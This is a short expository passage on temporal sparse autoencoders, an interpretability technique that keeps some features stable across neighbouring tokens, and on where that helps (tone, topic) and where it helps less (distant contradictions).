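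*Temporal sparse autoencoders*, introduced in 2025, are trained to give some features similar values at neighbouring tokens, while others can change from word to word. In the example of the letter, this would favour a formality feature that stays on rather than one that switches on and off. This suits tone, topic and language, which change slowly. It helps less with a contradiction between two distant sentences, or with a conversation whose last message reveals what the user meant earlier.
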